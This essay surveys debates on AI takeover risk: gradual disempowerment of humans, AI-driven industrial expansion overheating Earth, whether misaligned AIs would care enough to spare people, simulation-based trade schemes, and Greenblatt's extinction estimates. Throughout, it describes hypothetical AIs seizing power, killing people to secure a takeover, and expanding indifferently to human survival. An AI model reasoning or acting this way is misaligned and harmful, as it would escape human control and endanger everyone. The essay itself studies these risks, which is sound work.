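A less familiar argument concerns culture. Songs, religions and political ideas have always depended on people to spread, so a belief that ruined everyone who held it would tend to run out of believers. AIs can write, recommend and read, so ideas could spread among them, or through AI companions to lonely people, whether or not those ideas benefited humans.

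Each loss makes the others harder to repair. If AI companies earned most of a country's income, they could outspend everyone else on lobbying and on the systems that deliver voters' news. Voters who spend their evenings talking to these companies' products may see little reason to regulate the companies, and lighter regulation would let them replace more workers.

The state could tax the companies and pay everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that this would shift the burden of supporting people onto the state. People would depend on the government for their food, while the government would depend on a handful of companies for its revenue. The government would therefore lose little financially if it let the payments fall behind rents.

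In this account, neglect harms people even though no AI wants to hurt them. A minister might close a school that brings in no revenue, or a chain might shut its shop in a town where nobody has money, and people could starve as a result. The AIs don't have to be misaligned in the usual sense, because every one of them could be doing what its owner asked.

### Governments that don't need their taxpayers

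Some governments already get much of their revenue from oil or minerals rather than from their citizens' work. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) use these "rentier states" to predict how governments and companies would treat people once AI did the work. They argue that the powerful look after ordinary people because it pays, or because ordinary people can remove them from power. A government that lives on oil has less need to build schools, and one that lived on AI would need them even less, since oil states still need some workers, such as truck drivers. Oil states also have a reason to develop the rest of their economies, because oil runs out.

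Oil money does not always lead governments to neglect their people. Drago and Laine cite Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two poor countries that came to earn slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. Each had an autocrat who ruled for decades. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell from 263 to 109, and the president's circle kept most of the money.

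Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threat of revolt. Oman's sultan came to power during a rebellion in the south, so he had reason to win support by providing clinics and schools. But Drago and Laine expect AI surveillance and cheap drones to make revolts much easier to put down, and a ruler who no longer feared revolt could withdraw an earlier ruler's concessions.

Norway is the best-known exception. Its government gets about 30 per cent of its revenue from oil and has saved more than $1.7 trillion in a public fund, over $300,000 for each citizen. Norway was already a stable democracy with honest officials, working courts and a critical press when it found oil. Drago and Laine cite research finding that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

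They treat Norway as an example that few countries can follow. But several of the countries most likely to collect taxes from AI companies are also established democracies, so Norway may be a better guide for them than Equatorial Guinea. The main weakness of the comparison is that Norway still needs its citizens. They pay most of the other 70 per cent of its revenue, run its ministries and serve in its army. No country has yet tested whether a democracy would survive if its citizens did none of this.

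Alaska shows how a transfer can shrink even where the recipients vote. Since 1982 the state has paid residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016, with oil prices low, the governor cut the dividend roughly in half. The state's supreme court upheld the cut the next year because residents have no right to any particular amount. The governor didn't win another term, but his successors haven't had to restore the old formula.

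Drago and Laine also suggest testing their prediction by tracking the share of government revenue that comes from taxes on companies. In 2022, that share averaged 11.5 per cent across members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. If it rose towards the share that oil states get from oil, governments would be starting to depend on AI for their revenue.

### Could aligned AIs look after people's interests?

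In 2026 Robert Wiblin interviewed David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, for the 80,000 Hours podcast. Wiblin objected that if humans own and operate all the AIs, the profits are human income, so people don't become poorer as a group. He is right about total income, but a few thousand shareholders could receive nearly all of it.

Duvenaud argues that even an AI perfectly aligned with its owner wouldn't protect people in general, because ordinary competition would still set off a race to the bottom. In an invented example, AI companies in two countries earn 10 per cent a year and reinvest what is left after tax. One country takes 30 per cent of their profits to support its people, and the other takes 5 per cent. After 30 years, the companies in the first country have grown almost eightfold, and those in the second about fifteenfold. If the countries are rivals, the first may cut its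 payments to people to catch up, even if every AI in it is aligned with its owner.

The race is not inevitable. The first country's people are still much better off than they were. Falling behind hurts them only if the second country uses its lead against them or attracts their companies. The two countries could also agree on a common tax rate, though they would need to enforce it.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* goes further than Wiblin and questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad. Humans are often selfish and incompetent, and an aligned AI might get people more of what they want than they could themselves, so refusing to hand over control could be a grave mistake. The essay puts gradual disempowerment at about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

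A defender of Kulveit and colleagues replied that AIs inside an institution would probably serve the institution rather than the people nominally in charge of it. An AI in a tax office, for example, would be good at collecting taxes, whatever the minister would have wanted on reflection. The same defender pointed out that formal power can become empty, as in the United Kingdom, where the government does many things in the King's name that he doesn't decide. British monarchs kept their palaces after losing power because the voters who gained it liked having a monarch, but AIs that gained power might not favor shareholders in the same way.

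In a LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one reader thought that AIs would probably be aligned well enough to prevent blatant lying and tampering with measurements, so people would at least know what was happening to them. He found it more plausible that a few people would end up with all the power than that everyone would lose it. He also wanted more concrete scenarios and more evidence than the example of the rentier states. That criticism is fair, particularly of the paper's account of culture, which has no real test case. But even if a few owners of AI kept power, most people would be about as badly off as if no human did.

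### Would voters act in time?

If people lose their property and power slowly, they should be able to see it coming. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* asks why they couldn't respond to the problems as they emerge. A large majority that cares strongly about something can usually get a law passed, and millions of people who had just lost their wages would care a great deal. Democratic governments spend heavily on pensioners, who will never work again, which seems to support this optimism.

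Pensioners have advantages that obsolete workers might lack. They vote in large numbers, and the workers who pay for their pensions have parents and expect to grow old themselves. This is Assadi's reasoning about who would be next. It works well between generations of humans, but it doesn't apply to AIs, because they won't become human.

Voters might also act too late. If wages hold up until shortly before they collapse, as in Korinek and Suh's model, the strongest warning would come when workers were about to lose the power to strike. In a 2026 paper summarised in *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, Subramanyam Sahoo describes a trap in which governments delegate decisions to AI because people are slow, and officials then get out of practice. This makes delegating the next decision look more sensible, until nobody is left who could take the work back.

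*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* casts doubt on Kulveit and colleagues' assumption that today's institutions serve people well enough for voters and consumers to correct the institutions' mistakes. If that assumption is too optimistic, people have less to lose than Kulveit and colleagues suppose, but are also less able to stop the decline.

Another criticism is that accounts in which people gradually lose power assume uninterrupted progress in AI throughout. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes this assumption and examines the mechanisms in two such accounts, by Kulveit and colleagues and by Atoosa Kasirzadeh. The assumption is a strong one for a process that takes decades, because mass unemployment could bring riots, a financial crash or a government elected to shut down data centres, any of which might halt progress. But an interruption would have to withstand competition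 between countries, because a government that stopped alone would give its rivals the lead.

Most of the proposed remedies are meant to take effect while people still have something to bargain with. *The Intelligence Curse* calls for technology that keeps people economically relevant instead of replacing them. Duvenaud describes plans for an index that would track how much influence people are losing. Governments could also give every citizen shares in AI companies. Shares would be harder to take away than a yearly payment, just as the Indian princes' palaces were harder to take away than their yearly payments. The companies would have most reason to agree while they still needed workers, customers and permission to build.

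## Could an AI that ignores people still kill them?

An AI that neither feared people nor wanted anything from them could still kill them. Its industry might make the Earth too hot to live on, or take the land and sunlight people need to grow food. The danger would depend mainly on how fast that industry grew and how soon most of it left the Earth.

Soares makes the general argument in *But why would the AI kill us?*, which considers an AI that is truly indifferent to humans and all other sentient life. Like almost any agent, it could use more energy and matter. Its industry would start on Earth and eventually use up or alter something people can't live without, and the AI would have no reason to stop. Soares stresses that this is only part of the case for expecting extinction, because it assumes the AI is indifferent.

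Yudkowsky and Soares tell a story about such an AI, called Sable, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As The Spectator summarises it, Sable builds tiny factories, and fusion-powered generators that copy themselves every hour. Solar cells darken the sky and crops fail. Then the oceans boil as the planet heats to temperatures only machines can stand.

### How fast could machines multiply?

Hourly copying is an extreme assumption, but much slower growth could also be dangerous. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) assumes no new technology beyond AI that can do people's work and the robots for it to operate. He uses US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another to calculate how fast the whole system could reproduce itself if machines did all the labour, and finds that output could double about once a year. Growth would be slower at first, with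 electricity generation taking about four years to double and another two to double again. Today's economy grows far more slowly because new factories are useless without workers to staff them, so people consume about four-fifths of what they produce.

In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4*, Binder drops the assumption that technology stays fixed. He designs a solar grid with panels that need much less material because they last one year instead of twenty-five. Within roughly ten days, such a grid could produce as much energy as it took to make. After allowing for factories and delays, he calculates that the grid could double every ten days to a month. This is an upper limit, not a forecast. It relies on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale, and Binder accepts that chips and robots may be harder to multiply than power stations.

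### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy a machine uses ends up as heat, and the Earth can get rid of heat only by radiating it into space. According to Briefly's *Forget woke chatbots*, Yudkowsky said on the podcast Hard Fork that if fusion plants and computing centres expanded unchecked, "the humans get cooked in a very literal sense". The heat would be a side effect, since the AI would gain nothing from it.

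Energy use would have to double between twelve and thirteen times to match the sunlight the Earth absorbs. In *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman says that roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight reach the top of the atmosphere. The Earth reflects some of this and absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts, which is about 6,000 times the roughly 2 × 10¹³ watts that people use.

The power a body radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature. If S is the absorbed sunlight and W is the added heat, the Earth warms until

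new temperature = old temperature × ((S + W) / S)^(1/4).

The old temperature here is the Earth's effective temperature, which is how warm it would have to be to radiate what it does if it had no atmosphere. That is about 255 kelvin, or −18 °C. If W equals S, the new temperature is 255 × 2^(1/4), or about 303 kelvin, which is 48 °C warmer. The same arithmetic gives the following figures:

| Energy use compared with today | Eventual warming | Time if use grows 1% a year | Time if it doubles yearly |
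|---|---|---|---|
| 128 times | 1 °C | 490 years | 7 years |
| 1,024 times | 10 °C | 700 years | 10 years |
| 6,000 times | 48 °C | 870 years | 12.5 years |

The slow case agrees with *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024), which finds that an Earth-like planet would become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years if its energy use grew by around 1 per cent a year.

These figures are simple arithmetic, not a climate forecast. They ignore the time the oceans take to warm. At 6,000 times today's energy use, the extra heat would take about 70 years to warm the whole ocean by 48 °C, but only a few years to warm the top 100 metres by that much. They also assume that the atmosphere traps heat as it does now, but warmer air would hold more water vapour and trap more heat. Climate scientists estimate that a planet with oceans can radiate only around 300 watts per square metre before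 its water starts to evaporate without limit. The Earth already radiates about 240, and about 1,500 times today's energy use would supply the other 60. The formula therefore probably understates the danger at high levels of energy use.

The most important simplification is about where the energy comes from. Nuclear power, fossil fuels and power beamed down from space all add heat. Solar panels on the ground mostly don't, because the sunlight they catch would have warmed the Earth anyway. An AI that ran on ground-based solar power would be more likely to kill people by taking their land than by heating the planet.

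*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) warns that the Earth's energy balance leaves only a thin margin for heat from a growing computing industry. The industry is still very far from using up that margin, since the world's data centres give off less than a millionth as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the Sun.

An AI would also have its own reason to keep the Earth from overheating, because computers need cooling. But many chips work at 85 °C, while a healthy person dies within hours in humid air at about 35 °C. An AI that limited the heat only to protect its machines could let the Earth get much too hot for people.

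### Changes to the air and the oceans

Carbon dioxide could do serious harm sooner than waste heat. Binder estimates that an automated economy that gave up fossil fuels would double about every two years instead of every year. After eight years it would be 16 times its original size, while an economy that kept burning them could be 256 times its original size. An AI that wanted fast economic growth and didn't care about the climate would have a strong reason to burn coal and gas.

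The supply of fuel limits the damage. Binder puts known reserves of coal, oil and gas at about 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon, and total resources at 7,500 billion tonnes or more. The United Nations' climate panel estimates that each 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the planet by about 0.45 °C. At that rate, burning the reserves would add around 1.7 °C and burning all the resources about 12 °C, although the estimate is unreliable for so large an amount. Warming of 1.7 °C would be a disaster for many people but would not kill everyone, while 12 °C might make much of the tropics unlivable.

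Boiling the oceans would take far more energy than killing people. Even if the Earth retained extra heat equal to all the sunlight it absorbs, evaporating the oceans would take nearly a thousand years. Sable does it quickly only because its generators multiply every hour. Crops would fail long before the oceans boiled away, so the argument doesn't depend on that happening.

### Land, minerals and living things

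Binder calculates that solar panels covering all the land on Earth would supply about 6 × 10¹⁵ watts, some 330 times what people use now. Energy use would reach that level after between eight and nine doublings. If it doubled every year, the land would run out in the ninth year, and if it doubled every two weeks, in about four months. Half the land would still be free one doubling before it ran out, so people might see little reason for alarm until late.

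Taking farmland for solar power would be seizure, because the AI would want the fields themselves. It could use deserts first, and cropland covers only about a tenth of the Earth's land. But as long as the AI depended on solar power from the Earth's surface, leaving people their fields would noticeably reduce the energy it could collect.

Minerals might run out before land. Generating about five times the world's present power supply with Binder's design would exhaust known reserves of iodine and caesium, though he thinks other designs could do without the caesium. Covering all the land would take 5.3 billion tonnes of copper, but known resources are 1.5 billion tonnes, enough for a little over a quarter of it. An AI short of copper could switch to aluminium for many uses. It could also strip the wiring and pipes from people's buildings, which hold hundreds of millions of tonnes of copper.

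Soares also expects an indifferent AI to burn living things as fuel. He says a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting sunlight over the same area for a day, though he was quoting the figure from memory and warned that he had not checked it for years. This looks about right for land. The world's plants, animals and microbes contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, and burning them all would release roughly 2 × 10²² joules.

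That is about 30 years of humanity's present energy use, so it could be useful to an AI that had just taken over and was short of power. But the Earth absorbs as much energy from the Sun in two days, which is why Christiano calls the gain a rounding error. Burning human bodies would provide less energy than the Earth absorbs in a minute. An AI would therefore have little reason to burn people for fuel, but it might still burn the forests and crops they depend on.

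### Sunlight captured in space

*On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light years of the Earth. An AI with very large goals would probably want its energy, and might surround the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere). Soares argues that the biosphere would then freeze, which would kill people even if the AI never acted against them directly.

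An AI that collected the Sun's energy for computing might not freeze the Earth, because it would have to release that energy as heat. If the collectors orbited between the Sun and the Earth and gave off their heat evenly in all directions, about as much power would reach the Earth as before, but as infrared light. The planet would freeze only if the AI stored the energy, aimed its waste heat elsewhere or used much of the power for something like launching spacecraft.

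But plants can't grow on infrared, so people would still lose their crops. Growing food under lamps takes perhaps 5 to 10 kilowatts per person, which for eight billion people is two to four times the energy the world uses now. The AI could leave a gap for sunlight, but the gap would have to follow the Earth round the Sun, and an indifferent AI would have no reason to maintain it.

As with land, most of the loss would come at the end. If the number of collectors doubled every year, they would block only about 3 per cent of the sunlight five years before the sphere was complete.

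### Why wouldn't it just use space?

Shulman says the rest of the solar system has about 2 billion times as much solar energy and room to get rid of heat as the Earth. An AI would therefore probably end up doing most of its work there. But Soares answers that an AI could use both places, and that an indifferent one would take the Earth's resources as long as they were worth more than what it used up collecting them.

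His answer is less convincing while robots are scarce. A robot cutting down a forest can't also build a factory on the Moon, so an AI with few robots would put them wherever they achieved most. Once it had robots to spare, it would have a use for both places.

The AI would also begin with nearly all its machines on Earth. Suppose it has a billion tonnes of machinery here and sends a 1,000-tonne factory into space on the first day. If both double every year, the industry on Earth reaches about 6,000 times its original size after twelve and a half years, and the industry in space is still only a millionth as large as the one on Earth. The Earth could become too hot for people long before most of the industry was in space.

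The AI could avoid this by limiting its growth on Earth, or by finding ways to grow much faster in space, where a well-placed solar collector gets constant sunlight. Shulman expects waste heat to create pressure to move industry off the planet, and he sees little need for computer chips to be on Earth. If people still had power, that pressure would start when they became uncomfortable, but otherwise it might not start until the machines overheated.

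### Growth may be slow, or unwanted

A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* suggested that making advanced chips may be the main bottleneck, and that doubling their production every year with current technology would be difficult. Slower growth would leave more time to respond, but it would not remove the danger. If output doubled every five years instead of every year, energy use would take 50 years instead of 10 to reach about 1,000 times today's level.

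Growth might also stop by itself. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* argues that endless fast growth depends on the knife-edge assumption that doubling the capital always doubles the output. Suppose instead that output grows as capital to the power of 0.7, that the first machines can build their own replacements in a year, and that a tenth of all machines wear out annually. Growth then stops once output per machine has fallen to a tenth of its starting level, because everything the machines make goes into replacing worn-out ones. By then output is about 215 times its original level, which implies only about 2 °C of warming from waste heat. With an exponent of 0.9, output grows about a billionfold. The safety of people on Earth could therefore depend on this exponent, which nobody has measured for an automated economy.

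An AI may also not want to grow that much. Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little* compares this hope to wanting a version of the chess program Stockfish that wins every game without trying to keep all its pawns. Somebody could build that version, but it would be more complicated than the ordinary one, which defends every pawn because that helps it win. Yudkowsky adds that an AI with a hundred different wants would keep seeking energy if a little more would always serve just one of them.

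This supports the view that some AIs would eventually want all the sunlight, but it does not show that they would be in a hurry. An AI that planned to use the Sun for a billion years could wait ten years before expanding and lose very little. Soares gives one reason for haste, that distant galaxies keep moving beyond the reach of any spacecraft as the universe expands. Christiano mentions that an AI might also hurry because it cared much more about the near future than the far future, or because it wanted to turn the Earth in particular into a giant data centre.

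### A race between AIs

Competition could push even a patient AI to expand quickly. Christiano thinks pollution and heat from rapid industrialisation are a more plausible and more important danger than a Dyson sphere. He guesses that keeping the Earth livable would delay an AI's expansion by closer to a month than a year. That delay would hardly matter to AIs as a whole, but one AI that waited while its rivals didn't could fall behind them.

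How much an AI would lose by waiting depends on how fast industry is growing. If output doubles every year, an AI's rivals will be about 6 per cent larger than it is after it waits a month. If output doubles every two weeks, they will be more than four times as large. With Sable's hourly copying, waiting a day would leave it about 17 million times smaller than its rivals. An AI might accept a 6 per cent disadvantage to spare people, but the larger ones could make it lose a war.

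So rivalry between AIs matters most if they care about people a little. AIs with a mild preference for keeping people alive might act on it only when they felt safe from rivals, whereas completely indifferent AIs would ruin the Earth even without a race if they gained anything by it. This helps explain why Christiano thinks conflict between AIs is more likely to cause human deaths than pure indifference is.

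The rivals could agree to wait. An agreement to limit waste heat would be fairly easy to check, since satellites can measure the infrared light each region gives off. Stopping an AI from secretly preparing to expand would be harder, and a rival that grew fast enough might no longer need to keep the agreement.

This mechanism could operate without an AI takeover, and Binder describes the same pressure on governments that still control their machines. If the United States gave up automated industry and China did not, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. When output doubles every year, a two-year lead means four times the production. Even if both held back, some other country could get rich by allowing the robots, and Binder expects that one would. Unlike an indifferent AI, these governments would have citizens to protect from the heat, but each would be tempted to wait for the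 others to cut back first.

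## Would slight concern for people be enough to spare them?

A slight concern for people would probably be enough to stop an AI from destroying them through its expansion, because it would give up very little by sparing them. It would probably not be enough if killing people helped the AI win power. Researchers disagree about whether a misaligned AI would have even a slight concern, and whether that concern would be for people as they actually are.

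### The price of sparing people

Christiano guesses that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by one part in a billion to one part in a trillion. Greenblatt reached a similar view in his 2025 notes for Redwood Research. He thinks keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. With that delay, the AIs would lose well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually use.

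The delay costs something because the universe is expanding and carrying galaxies out of reach. A spacecraft that left today at almost the speed of light could eventually reach galaxies that are now within about 16.5 billion light years. If it left a year later, that limit would be about one light year closer. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so the share of galaxies lost in a year is about

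3 × 1 / 16.5 billion ≈ 1 in 5.5 billion.

A month's delay would cost about 1 part in 66 billion, which is within Christiano's range.

How much an AI would have to give up to spare people depends on what it preserves. Greenblatt thinks that leaving the Earth intact and growing mostly in space would delay the AI by less than three years, and probably less than one. Moving people into shelters and then wrecking the planet would require a smaller sacrifice. Scanning people's brains and running them as software, called uploads, might require even less, perhaps a trillionth of the AI's resources. An AI with a very faint concern for people might therefore keep them in shelters while the oceans boiled.

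To show how small these fractions are, Christiano points out that a trillionth of humanity's yearly income is about $100. People spend far more than that on protecting wild animals, on the fates of fictional characters and on honouring gods they doubt exist. If an AI gave human survival as much weight as humanity gives to its minor concerns, it would readily give up the resources needed to spare people.

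By the same arithmetic, a slight preference against people could also be decisive. One reader of Greenblatt's notes suggested that an AI might slightly want to make the Earth more beautiful or its economy more productive, in ways that would kill everyone. Greenblatt replied that such an AI could use a small share of its resources to keep people alive somewhere else and still do what it liked with the planet.

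### A billionth of the universe is still a lot

About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so a month's delay would lose roughly a third of a galaxy, or some 30 billion stars. The reader of Greenblatt's notes who imagined a wish to beautify the Earth also objected that even one galaxy is a lot to give up for something one cares about only slightly. A shopper who likes peaches a hundred times as much as apples may buy only peaches, rather than spend 1 per cent of her fruit budget on apples.

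Suppose an AI values each galaxy it can use for its main goal at 1 point. If sparing people delays it by a month, it loses about 0.3 points, so it spares them only if it values humanity's survival at more than 0.3 points. It would have to value eight billion people more than 30 billion stars' worth of whatever it wants most. A slight preference for people over an equal weight of machinery would be far too weak.

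The result is very different if the AI cares less about each extra galaxy the more it already has. Suppose doubling its galaxies adds 1 point, however many it starts with. A month's delay then loses the AI about 2 hundred-billionths of a point, and almost any concern for people outweighs that.

Greenblatt replied that by slight caring he means being willing to give up a billionth of one's resources, however large that amount is. He accepts that an AI which cared only about the final arrangement of matter would not do this. But people often care about more than that. He thinks even people with fairly utilitarian views, who aim to produce as much good as possible, probably wouldn't kill everyone on a planet to gain a galaxy.

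Sparing people would take few of an AI's resources, but this helps them only if its concern for them doesn't become trivial compared with the size of the universe. Some of Greenblatt's critics think a superintelligence would be very unlikely to have such concern. Greenblatt thinks it is natural but not guaranteed.

### Would training leave some kindness?

Christiano's main evidence that an AI might care a little about people is that humans are somewhat kind, meaning they want weak creatures that already exist to get what they want. He thinks people would give well over a millionth of their resources to helping such creatures, even though humans evolved without any effort to make them kind.

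Christiano expects an AI's preferences to be messy, and the more separate preferences it has, the more likely it is that one of them is kind. Training would put little pressure on an AI to lose a concern that used only a billionth of its resources. Developers also train language models to imitate people, who are often kind, and reward them for seeming considerate. Christiano could accept a 50 per cent chance that AIs will be kind, or somewhat lower, but thinks a figure close to zero is unreasonable.

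Yudkowsky traces human kindness to accidents of history. People's ancestors traded favours, lived among relatives and predicted one another by imagining themselves in the other's place. AI training has few close equivalents of these conditions. Christiano answers that if kindness can arise in many separate ways, it is probably not rare, and AIs may develop it in ways of their own.

Kindness might also disappear as an AI came to understand the world better. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, compared such kindness to reverence for the spirits once thought to make crops grow. People lost that reverence because they stopped believing there was anything there to respect, not because they decided to be cruel. Christiano doubts that humans would drop nearly all their concern for existing creatures if they had more time to think. This disagreement is hard to settle by studying today's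 AIs.

### Caring about the wrong thing

Soares's main reply is that how much an AI cares about people matters only if it cares in the right way. He and Yudkowsky argue in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a supplement to their book, that the right kind of concern is a narrow target. They doubt that developers could produce even a tiny amount of it with today's coarse and indirect training methods.

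Yudkowsky and Soares offer illustrations, not predictions, of what an AI might do if it spent a billionth of the universe on "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish until somebody wished for humanity's destruction. It might hold people forever to the moral views of the 2020s, or count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that outnumber every other kind of animal.

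An AI's other preferences could also distort its concern for people. People who want to conserve nature might still remove the mosquitoes that kill children, or the parasites that eat their hosts alive. Similarly, an AI that wanted to preserve humanity might first edit people to suit its tastes.

Christiano thinks ordinary kindness is less fragile than this. In his view, if you try to help someone and they hate what you propose, you try something else. You can notice that they object to being killed without having a complete theory of what is good for them. Soares doubted that even humans would be kind in this way. He expected that humans who met a young alien species would teach the aliens about friendship instead of giving them what they wanted.

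After the exchange, Soares took a little more seriously the possibility that a misaligned AI would keep people alive and warp them rather than kill them. The aliens in his example would also survive, but they would lose control of what they became.

A reader of Greenblatt's notes argued that if AIs picked up a little respect for people's wishes, alignment should be fairly easy, because developers could amplify that respect. That doesn't follow, because developers would have to find it among the AI's other preferences and then make it strong enough to outweigh any goal that takeover would serve. Much less concern is enough for an AI to spare people during its expansion, since it only has to outweigh a tiny gain. But Soares would still be right that the small size of the sacrifice doesn't help if the AI cares about the wrong thing.

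Language models can already describe many outcomes that people would hate, as GPT-4o did when Thorstad asked it about curing cancer. An AI that wanted to respect people's wishes would therefore be unlikely to confuse them with the wishes of nematodes. But this ability does not show that training makes an AI want to respect people's wishes.

### Could somebody else pay for human survival?

An AI that cared nothing for people might still keep them alive if someone else gave it a reason to. As it spread through space, it might meet an alien civilisation that would offer it something in exchange for living humans. Greenblatt thinks it very likely that some powerful beings care about things like human survival, even if aligning AI is very hard.

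The aliens might not want for people what people would want for themselves. They might pay for a zoo, or be content with stored records of human brains. Soares accepts that an AI might save such records to sell, but he calls this death. Greenblatt would be surprised if the highest bidder wanted something nearly as bad for people as killing them.

A stranger proposal relies on what philosophers call acausal trade, in which two parties with no contact each do something for the other because each can predict that the other will do the same. For example, two hikers who never meet but use the same remote hut in different months might each leave firewood for the other if each could work out that they reason alike.

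Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, describes a version that uses simulations:

1. In some possible future, humans succeed in building an aligned superintelligence and come to control a large part of the universe.
2. They simulate many civilisations that are about to build advanced AI. The simulations are so realistic that a young AI inside one cannot tell that it is not in the real world.
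3. If an AI takes over a simulated world, spares the people and rewrites its own code so that it will never harm them, the humans outside give it ten real planets. If it doesn't, the best it can expect is a computer to run on.
4. An AI that takes over the real world can't rule out that it is in one of these simulations, so it has a reason to spare people there too.

Suppose sparing people costs the AI one planet. If p is the chance that it is in such a simulation, sparing them pays when

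10p > 1 − p,

which means that p must be more than 1/11, or about 9 per cent. The AI has to change its code early, before it becomes clever enough to find out whether its world is real. It can then take over the rest of the universe without endangering the people on Earth.

If sparing people also delayed the AI by a month, it would lose about a third of a galaxy, so a reward of ten planets would be far too small. The reward might have to be several galaxies. A civilisation with billions of galaxies could give up that many, but it would need a stronger wish to do so than it would for ten planets.

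The proposal works only if some civilisations succeed, because those that fail have nothing to offer in trade. Soares thinks success may be too rare. He uses the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. If humanity's survival depended on winning 75 independent coin flips, humans would survive in only about 1 in 4 × 10²² of the branches, by weight. Even if the survivors offered everything they had, it would not be enough to obtain one star for those who failed.

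Matolcsi does not believe the chance of success is so small. He adds that the survivors' history could have split from ours 200 years ago, when the outcome was more open. Soares also suspects the survivors would have better uses for their resources. Matolcsi answers that only a few survivors would need to contribute, and promises to give some of his own share if he survives to receive one.

The reasoning is coherent, but nobody can test whether an AI would act on it. The AI would have to take such simulations seriously and judge that their creators would reward kindness rather than something else. When a reader asked Greenblatt how much of his hope depended on trade, he guessed about 60 per cent, and attributed the other 40 per cent to AIs caring about people for their own sake. His hope therefore depends more on deals with unknown parties than on anything researchers could measure in an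 AI.

### When slight concern fails

Sparing people is a small sacrifice only for a patient AI. An AI that valued each year 1 per cent less than the year before would lose about 1 part in 1,200 of its future's value from a month's delay, more than 50 million times what a patient AI would lose. Greenblatt notes that most kinds of impatience would also make takeover less likely. An impatient AI has less to gain from a takeover whose rewards take years to arrive, and more reason to accept a deal now.

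Sparing people also takes a larger sacrifice when AIs are in a race and can't agree to slow down, because an AI that stops to protect people may fall behind. An AI with a slight preference for keeping people alive might also never act on it. Greenblatt observes that human organisations are bad at small tasks unrelated to their main work, even when the tasks need few resources, because they still take somebody's attention. He thinks AIs in charge of a huge industrial expansion might handle such tasks better, and considers this kind of failure unlikely.

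Slight concern for people is least likely to prevent killings that would help an AI take power. Suppose that killing a billion people would raise its chance of a successful takeover from 90 to 91 per cent. Sparing them would mean giving up, in expectation, 1 per cent of everything it hoped to gain, which is ten million times as much as a billionth. An AI would have to care about people a great deal to accept that loss, and an AI that cared that much might not attempt a takeover.

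Slight concern for people can protect them from an AI that is otherwise indifferent to them, but not from one that sees them as rivals or wants to kill or alter them.

### Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AIs take over, there is a 25 per cent chance of human extinction, and that on average about half of all people alive would die. His definition of death includes any change that turns someone into a very different person without their informed consent. He defines extinction as the takeover leaving no humans alive within 300 years, and counts people who willingly become uploads as survivors.

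| Cause | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die, including the cases of extinction |
| An active wish to kill or alter people | 4% | 8% chance that many people die |
| The takeover itself | 5% | About 25% of people die on average |
| All causes | About 25% | About 50% of people die on average, including the cases of extinction |

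The figures for the takeover apply only if industrial expansion does not cause extinction. The three chances of extinction add up to 24 per cent, which he rounds to 25. If people avoid extinction, he expects about 35 per cent of them to die. That adds roughly another 25 per cent of humanity on average, bringing the expected death toll to about half.

He derives the figure for industrial expansion from his views on slight concern. He thinks there is an 85 per cent chance that AIs have at least a small motive to keep people alive, whether from kindness or from trade, and about a 20 per cent chance that such a motive isn't enough. That gives people a 68 per cent chance of being safe from expansion (0.85 × 0.8). He raises this to about 75 per cent because some AIs may care a lot more, and others may not want to expand quickly.

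These figures roughly distinguish between deaths from indifference and deaths from rivalry. Expansion is three times as likely as the takeover to cause extinction, but the expected deaths are much closer: about 30 per cent of people from expansion and 21 per cent from the takeover (25 per cent in the 85 per cent of cases where expansion does not cause extinction). If every AI were certain to care slightly about people and to act on it, most of the deaths from expansion would not happen. On Greenblatt's figures, about a quarter of humanity would still die, on average, as AIs fought for power or tried to keep it.

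The separation isn't perfect, because his figure for expansion also covers people whom AIs kill for being mildly in the way, and his figure for the takeover includes failed attempts by other AIs.

Some readers of Greenblatt's notes thought he had underestimated deaths from the takeover. Missiles, sabotage and rival AIs could threaten an AI only slightly more capable than humanity, and one reader thought it would release an engineered virus as soon as it had enough robots to manage without humans. Greenblatt answered that human coups usually kill few people, and that an AI could gather power slowly without provoking a response. Mass killing might also have diminishing returns, since it is unclear that killing 90 per cent of people would help the AI much more than killing 30 per cent.

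The comparison with coups is weak because coup leaders usually want a population to rule and foreign buyers for the country's exports. An AI that could run its own industry might need neither. Greenblatt's point about provoking a response is more convincing, at least while people can still fight back.

### Higher and lower estimates

Christiano puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50 per cent. Greenblatt's 50 per cent is a slightly different quantity, the average share of people who would die. Greenblatt expects the most deaths from industrial expansion, while Christiano worries most about war between AIs. Part of this difference comes from classification, since Greenblatt counts a race between AIs under expansion.

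Yudkowsky and Soares are much more pessimistic. In a short answer on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone than that it keeps people alive, without giving a percentage. They compare their book's title to shouting to a friend that he will die if he drinks poison, even though a doctor might conceivably save him.

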